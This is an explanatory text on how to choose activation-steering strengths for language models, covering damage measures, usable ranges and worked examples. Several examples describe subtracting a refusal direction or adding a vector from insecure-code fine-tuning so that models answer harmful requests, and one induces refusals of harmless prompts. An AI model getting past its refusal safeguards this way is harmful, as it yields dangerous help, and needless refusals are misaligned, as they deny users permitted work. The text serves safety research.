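A rise of 0.1 nats per token adds up over a text, making the two models easy to tell apart. Suppose the unsteered model writes a 200-token text, and someone scores it with both models and picks the one that gives it the higher probability. If the changes at each token are small and independent, they will pick correctly more than 99% of the time when the forward score is 0.1 nats per token, and about 84% of the time when it is 0.01. This doesn't show that either model is worse, but a change of 0.1 nats at every token is much larger than a change of 0.1 nats at the start of a reply.

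*LocUS* allows perplexity to double, which is a rise of 0.69 nats for a single text. Dang and Ngo instead set an absolute perplexity limit of 2.0, so the rise it allows depends on the starting point. A model that starts at 1.5 can rise by 0.29 nats. The unsteered model in the earlier test of several values at once starts at 2.27, which is already over the limit.

The figure of 0.69 nats is only approximate for *LocUS*, because *LocUS* averages the perplexities of separate passages. For example, if two passages have perplexities of 10 and 100, and the second rises to 210 while the first stays at 10, the average perplexity doubles from 55 to 110, but the average NLL rises by only 0.37 nats per token.

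### Why a limit on one measurement doesn't carry over to another

In the earlier three-token example, promoting "cocoa" gave a forward score of 0.14 nats and a reverse score of 0.63, while promoting "tea" gave 0.56 and −0.28. A limit of 0.3 nats on the forward score would therefore allow only the "cocoa" vector, while the same limit on the reverse score would allow only the "tea" vector.

Whether a vector passes a limit can also depend on which text is tested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports a vector that almost tripled perplexity on Wikipedia text but left the model's own answers as coherent as they were without steering. That vector would fail a rule that lets perplexity double, but it would easily pass a 90% coherence rule.

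Whether a vector passes a limit also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, with the push towards "cocoa", the token appears 17% of the time and the forward score is 0.14 nats, which would fail a limit of 0.1. At temperature 0.5, with both models' logits divided by 0.5 before scoring, "cocoa" appears 7% of the time and the forward score falls to 0.07 nats, so the same vector passes.

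An absolute limit on perplexity is even more sensitive to decoding. The unsteered toy model in the first section has a perplexity of 2.83 on its own text under ordinary sampling, but exactly 2.0 under greedy decoding. Dang and Ngo used greedy decoding, so their limit may suit their own tests and still flag an undamaged model that samples at temperature 1. *Angular Steering* (2025) lists mean perplexities between 2.9 and 5.6, all above 2.0, for steered text from Qwen2.5-3B, which Dang and Ngo also tested.

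A limit on perplexity needs a separate limit on repetition, because repetitive text can have low perplexity. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) separates the two effects in a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write its tokens from left to right. The paper compares rules for choosing tokens, and one rule produced text with lower perplexity but more repeated four-token sequences. Perplexity was still lower under this rule in a regression that controlled for repetition and word variety, so repetition didn't explain the whole difference. The same analysis could show whether a steered model stays under a perplexity limit only because it repeats itself.

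### How to justify a limit

A test can't reliably enforce a limit smaller than the random variation between its runs. If the protocol's check on two sets of unsteered texts often gives a reverse score as large as 0.03 nats, a limit of 0.02 would reject vectors by chance. But this variation shrinks as the sample grows, so a large enough test can detect effects that nobody would notice in use. Researchers can therefore use the variation to judge whether a test is precise enough, but not to decide how much damage is acceptable.

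One possible limit is the KL divergence between two models trained in the same way from different random starting points. This limit doesn't shrink with more text, and most users would accept a difference of that size, since neither model is damaged. It may be too generous, because two good models can disagree widely about wording.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same length can show whether its direction is unusually damaging. A researcher could require it to do no more damage than 95% of them, but this wouldn't work as a limit on strength, because the damage from random vectors also grows with their length. If vectors of a given length destroy the text whatever their direction, a steering vector of that length could still pass. At lower strengths the rule may be too strict, because most random vectors do little damage but also have little effect on behaviour.

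A more useful reference point is the damage from a change many users already accept, such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A test could have the unsteered model write texts, score them with the quantised version, and use the rise in NLL as the limit for steering. The prompts, sampling settings and score must be the same for the quantised and steered models.

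Suppose quantisation does 0.02 nats of damage per token and a vector does 0.08 at α = 1. If damage grows with the square of the strength, lowering α to 0.5 should reduce the vector's damage to the limit of 0.02, and a new measurement at that strength can confirm it. The researcher should choose the quantised format in advance, because storing weights in 4 bits usually does more damage than storing them in 8.

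Two changes to a model can have the same average effect but do different kinds of damage. Quantisation tends to spread small errors over many tokens, while a vector that promotes "cocoa" may concentrate its damage where the word is plausible. In the earlier arithmetic example, the change at one digit usually made the answer wrong, yet it would be well within a limit of 0.02.

Measuring task loss addresses this problem most directly. The researcher first decides how large a drop in accuracy a user could tolerate, say 2 points, then measures accuracy and the forward score at several strengths. The limit is the forward score at which accuracy has dropped by 2 points. At an accuracy of 72%, about 2,000 questions are needed for a standard error of 1 point, although comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same questions usually reduces that number.

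A limit set this way needs to be checked on vectors that weren't used to set it. If two vectors have the same forward score but one lowers accuracy by 1 point and the other by 6, the score can't replace measuring accuracy on the task. Strength alone isn't a reliable substitute either. At a strength of 12%, Donnelly and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 3.4, 0.2 and 4.8 points in three overlapping groups of layers. The standard errors were about 2 points, so some of that spread may be chance, but the group with the smallest loss also had the largest effect.

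## When is steering too weak to matter, and when is it too strong to be safe?

A steering strength is usable if its effect can be distinguished from both no steering and steering with random vectors of the same length, and if its damage stays within a stated limit. Some vectors have no usable strength, because the text breaks down at strengths too low to produce the intended effect.

### How the usable range can be empty

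For weak pushes, a short calculation shows whether a usable strength exists. Suppose that at α = 1 a vector raises the target's logit by a and does b nats of damage. Because the rise grows with α, a user who needs a rise of at least e must choose α of at least e/a. Because the damage grows with α², a damage limit L allows α of at most √(L/b). Some strength meets both conditions only if

b · e² / a² ≤ L

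The left side is the damage at the lowest strength that has the required effect. At α = 1, vector A from the earlier comparison raises the logit by 2 with 0.10 nats of damage, and vector B raises it by 4 with 0.20 nats. If a user needs a rise of 4 and accepts up to 0.30 nats of damage, vector B is usable only in the narrow range from α = 1, where it has the required effect, to α = 1.22, where it reaches the damage limit. Vector A has no usable strength, because it needs α = 2 and does 0.40 nats of damage there.

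### A low damage score can mean that nothing happened

A rare token can stay rare even when its logit rises a lot, as the single-logit example showed. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.00001 makes it about 20 times as likely, but it would still appear in only about 4% of 200-token replies. In this case, the forward score is about 0.0002 nats per token. Someone who reported only this score could call the steering harmless without mentioning that it has almost no effect.

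Computing the token's probability at each position would detect even this small rise. Nearly any push towards the token is statistically significant on such a sensitive measure, so the user also needs to set a minimum useful effect. For example, a user might want the word to appear in at least a quarter of 200-token replies, which requires a logit rise of about 5.

Cao and colleagues tested a range of steering strengths, and the weakest had a perfect damage score. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between the two models' activations. They then added these vectors to the original model at layers 0 to 15 to see whether it would answer the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. An answer counted as harmful only if it was also coherent, so at strengths 2 and 2.5 there were at least as many coherent answers as harmful ones.

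| Strength | Coherent answers | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 |
| 2 | at least 27 | 27 |
| 2.5 | at least 117 | 117 |
| 3 | 63 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

At strength 1, every answer was coherent and one was harmful. The unsteered model gave zero or one harmful answers in separate runs, so steering at strength 1 had no detectable effect.

### Why the measured effect falls again at high strengths

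The number of harmful answers peaked at strength 2.5 and then fell to zero, because few coherent answers were left to count. At strength 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, but 40 of those were harmful, so the vector was still pushing the model towards harmful answers while making most of its answers incoherent.

Strengths 1 and 5 therefore have almost the same harm rate for opposite reasons. The harm rate alone also doesn't show whether strength 2.5 is usable, because up to 196 of the answers at that strength could have been incoherent.

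When steering is meant to reduce something, broken text can be mistaken for success. For example, in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B while the models wrote long stories. The vector came from a classifier that used a model's activations to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. Adding the vector should produce more of these social events, and subtracting it fewer. Another language model identified the events in each finished story.

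Jung and colleagues measured steering strength in multiples of how much each model's activations normally vary along the vector, and tested strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The pilot had 30 stories for each condition. The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, compared with no steering.

| Strength | OLMo, vector added | OLMo, vector subtracted | Gemma, vector added | Gemma, vector subtracted |
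|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +12.3 | −4.8 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| 8 | +8.2 | −9.4 | −11.7 | −13.9 |
| 16 | +12.8 | −26.3 | −23.7 | −23.7 |
| 32 | +31.1 | −32.6 | −26.5 | −26.5 |

OLMo changed in the intended direction at strengths 16 and 32, whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. At strength 16, one of its 60 steered stories was degenerate. Gemma showed no clear effect up to strength 4. At strength 8, 22 of 30 stories were degenerate with the vector added, and 29 of 30 with it subtracted. At strengths 16 and 32, every Gemma story was degenerate.

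Gemma's results at strengths 16 and 32 are the same whether the vector is added or subtracted, because none of those stories contained any events. Jung and colleagues scored such stories as zero, so the average fell from its unsteered value of 23.7 to zero. When the vector is subtracted, this fall is statistically significant and in the intended direction. A test that measured only the effect would therefore pass text that had completely broken down.

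None of the six strengths tested was usable on Gemma, but one between 4 and 8 could be. With 30 stories per condition, the test could have missed an effect of up to about 8 points at the lower strengths. The classifier predicted Gemma's next social event about as well as OLMo's, so good prediction did not guarantee a useful steering vector.

In a larger run with 100 OLMo stories per condition, adding the vector at strength 16 raised the share of social events by 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. The effects were larger at strength 32, but of the stories written with the vector added, 8 had disruptive repetition, 5 were degenerate and 7 had no events. These groups may overlap. A random vector also reduced the share of social events at both strengths, so part of the fall after subtracting the vector may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

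### A procedure for choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose finding the steering strength at which the model collapses, then searching below it. Random controls and a final check on new prompts can extend this method.

1. Express each strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer. Start with widely spaced strengths and increase them until the output clearly breaks down. Test random vectors of the same length alongside the steering vector.

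2. Find the lowest strength at which broken outputs become clearly more common than without steering. This is where collapse begins.

3. Test more closely spaced strengths below that point. Discard any that exceed the damage limit or have no more effect than random vectors. Among the rest, choose the strength with the largest effect, counting only intact outputs.

4. Test the chosen strength on held-out prompts. The effect should persist, and the whole confidence interval for the damage should lie within the limit.

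In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep of this kind for an art installation. In the installation, Llama-3.2-3B continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, and a vector makes the prose calmer or stormier. They tested eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the average activation length, at each of the model's 28 layers, and generated 20 continuations for each of the 224 settings. A classifier scored how stormy each continuation was, and a judge model rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

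Steering had the most effect in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence also fell there. For some settings, the text was so broken that the judge gave no ratings. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only settings with an average coherence above 2.5 and selected eight that ranged from calm to stormy.

The selected settings averaged 3.5 for coherence, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's passages. On the judge's scale, 2 means frequently disjointed and 3 means mostly readable but uneven, so a limit of 2.5 allows noticeable damage. That limit may suit an artwork about losing control, but it would be too loose for an assistant. The unsteered model's rating would be a fairer baseline than Conrad's, since the model may write less coherently than he does even without steering.

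### A worked example

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the difference between a model's activations on requests that call for refusal and on requests that call for an answer. Subtracting such a vector should make the model answer harmful requests. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B with 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, steering at the last prompt token and at every generated token.

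A judge model counted a response as compliant if it began to fulfil the request. A separate check counted it as degenerate if it repeated itself or ended in a loop. The vector in the table comes from a random sample of 128 requests of each kind ("random draw 1" in the paper). The last two columns show a random direction instead, as a control.

| Strength | Compliant | Degenerate | Compliant and intact | Random direction, compliant | Random direction, degenerate |
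|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| −4 | 34% | 0% | 34% | 5% | 0% |
| −6 | 71% | 1% | 70–71% | 4% | 0% |
| −8 | 84% | 32% | 52–68% | 4% | 0% |
| −10 | 59% | 89% | 0–11% | 5% | 0% |
| −12 | 23% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 34% |

The unsteered model complied with 3% of the requests. The share of degenerate responses rose from 1% at a steering strength of −6 to 32% at −8. The random direction caused no degeneration until −12, so the size of the added vector can't explain the degeneration at −8.

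With a limit of 5% degenerate responses, the strengths −2, −4 and −6 remain. At −2, compliance is only slightly above the controls. It exceeds the random direction by 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 4. At −6, compliance is 71%, which is far above both controls and the highest of the three, so the procedure selects −6. Bodin and colleagues' own limit of 10% gives the same result.

Steering at −6 produced more intact, compliant responses than the stronger steering at −8, although −8 had the highest compliance rate, at 84%. The compliant and degenerate shares at −8 add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the responses were both. This can happen when a response begins to answer the request and then gets stuck in a loop. At most 68% of the responses at −8 were therefore compliant and intact, compared with at least 70% at −6.

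The same vector's results on 100 requests from StrongREJECT can serve as the final check. At −6, the model complied with 68% of requests, compared with 1% without steering, and 2% of its responses were degenerate. This confirms the effect, but it doesn't quite establish that the degeneration rate is below 5%, because two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Testing 200 prompts and finding no more than four degenerate responses would establish a rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

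The table includes only even strengths, so the best strength could lie between −6 and −8. The 5% limit applies only to repetitive text, and every prompt was a harmful request. Before choosing −6, a user would need to measure the forward score and accuracy on ordinary prompts, where the same steering might do different damage.

The same procedure gives different results for other vectors, even though Bodin and colleagues scaled them all to the same length. The table shows the highest compliance on HarmBench within the 5% limit.

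| Source of the vector | Selected strength | Compliant | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of requests, as above | −6 | 71% | 1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | −8 | 72% | 3% |
| Do-Not-Answer, a safety dataset | −6 | 30% | 0% |
| Contrastive activation addition data, averaged over the answer | −6 | 18% | 3% |
| Contrastive activation addition data, at the answer letter | none | at most 4% | – |

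No strength makes the vector taken from the answer letter both effective and safe. Its compliance rate never rose above 4%, about the same as for the random direction, yet at a strength of −8 it made 69% of the responses degenerate. Reducing the strength can't fix this, so steering would have to use a different direction, or perhaps a different layer.

### Why the usable range moves

The range depends partly on the prompt. Bodin and colleagues also added the "random draw 1" vector to make Tülu refuse harmless requests, and recorded the lowest strength at which it refused each one. The median was 1 for OR-Bench and 3 for XSTest, two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but 5 for everyday instructions from Alpaca. A strength that has no visible effect on a request for a recipe may therefore make the model refuse a harmless question about medicines.

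Any single strength is a compromise between such prompts. The vector produced an intact, compliant response to 92% of the HarmBench and StrongREJECT requests at one or more strengths, compared with about 70% at −6 alone. Part of this gain comes from having several attempts at each request. The random direction succeeded on 12% of requests when success at any strength counted, although it never exceeded 5% on HarmBench at any single strength in the table.

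Wei and colleagues tried an adaptive method that chooses the strength for each passage by generating one candidate at each of the eight selected settings and keeping the one closest to the target storminess. The chosen passages' scores correlated with the target at 0.96, compared with 0.80 when the setting was fixed in advance for each target level. The same classifier chose and scored the passages, which favours the adaptive method, but the artist's ratings of a shuffled sample also correlated with the target, at 0.88. Wei and colleagues also found that making a calm passage stormy was easier than making a stormy one calm, so the usable range can differ between the two directions of a single vector.

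The range of usable strengths varies even among layers where steering has an effect. The typical activation in Tülu is 1.36 times as long at layer 16 as at layer 13, so a vector of fixed length makes a smaller relative change at layer 16. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, the ratio is 1.14. Expressing strength relative to activation length corrects for this difference but doesn't make all layers equally sensitive, as the Typhoon sweep showed.

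Steering several layers at once makes the strength even harder to choose, because a vector added at one layer also affects the layers after it. At strength 3, Cao and colleagues counted 40 harmful answers when they steered layers 0 to 15, 105 with layers 22 to 25, and one with layers 24 and 25. These groups differ in both depth and number of layers, so the results don't show which mattered more.

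Their paper also lists 73 harmful answers, not 105, for what appears to be the same setting at layers 22 to 25. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so the two runs may have differed in some detail. This discrepancy is a reason to repeat the measurement at the chosen strength before relying on it.

The highest safe steering strength is lower for longer replies. Suppose that steering makes 1% of 256-token replies degenerate. If each additional 256 tokens carried the same independent risk, nearly 8% of 2,048-token replies would be degenerate, which exceeds the 5% limit. The actual share is probably higher, because the model continues from its own damaged text.

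Wei and colleagues measured how damage builds up by letting the model continue from its own output for 529 passages of up to 150 tokens each. Without steering, 82% of passages were clean if the previous ten had all been clean, but only 28% if the previous ten had all been degenerate. Over the whole run, 50% of passages were degenerate without steering and 65% with the fixed choice of settings. In their sweep, they had rated only single continuations, so it couldn't show how much damage would build up.

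When the model could draw on its last 100 passages, using a classifier to reject degenerate candidates as they appeared reduced the share of degenerate passages to between a half and a third of its previous level. But the correlation with the target storminess fell from 0.96 to 0.79, partly because some of the calmest-looking candidates had drifted away from the story. Limiting damage can therefore also remove part of the apparent effect of steering.

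The number of steered positions often grows with the length of the reply. Cao and colleagues steered the prompt and only the first three generated tokens, so longer replies received no additional steering. Bodin and colleagues steered every generated token, about 256 in their tests, and the same method would steer about 2,000 in a reply eight times as long. The effects add up, so a strength chosen on short replies needs to be retested at the longest length users will request, with the same rule for which positions to steer.
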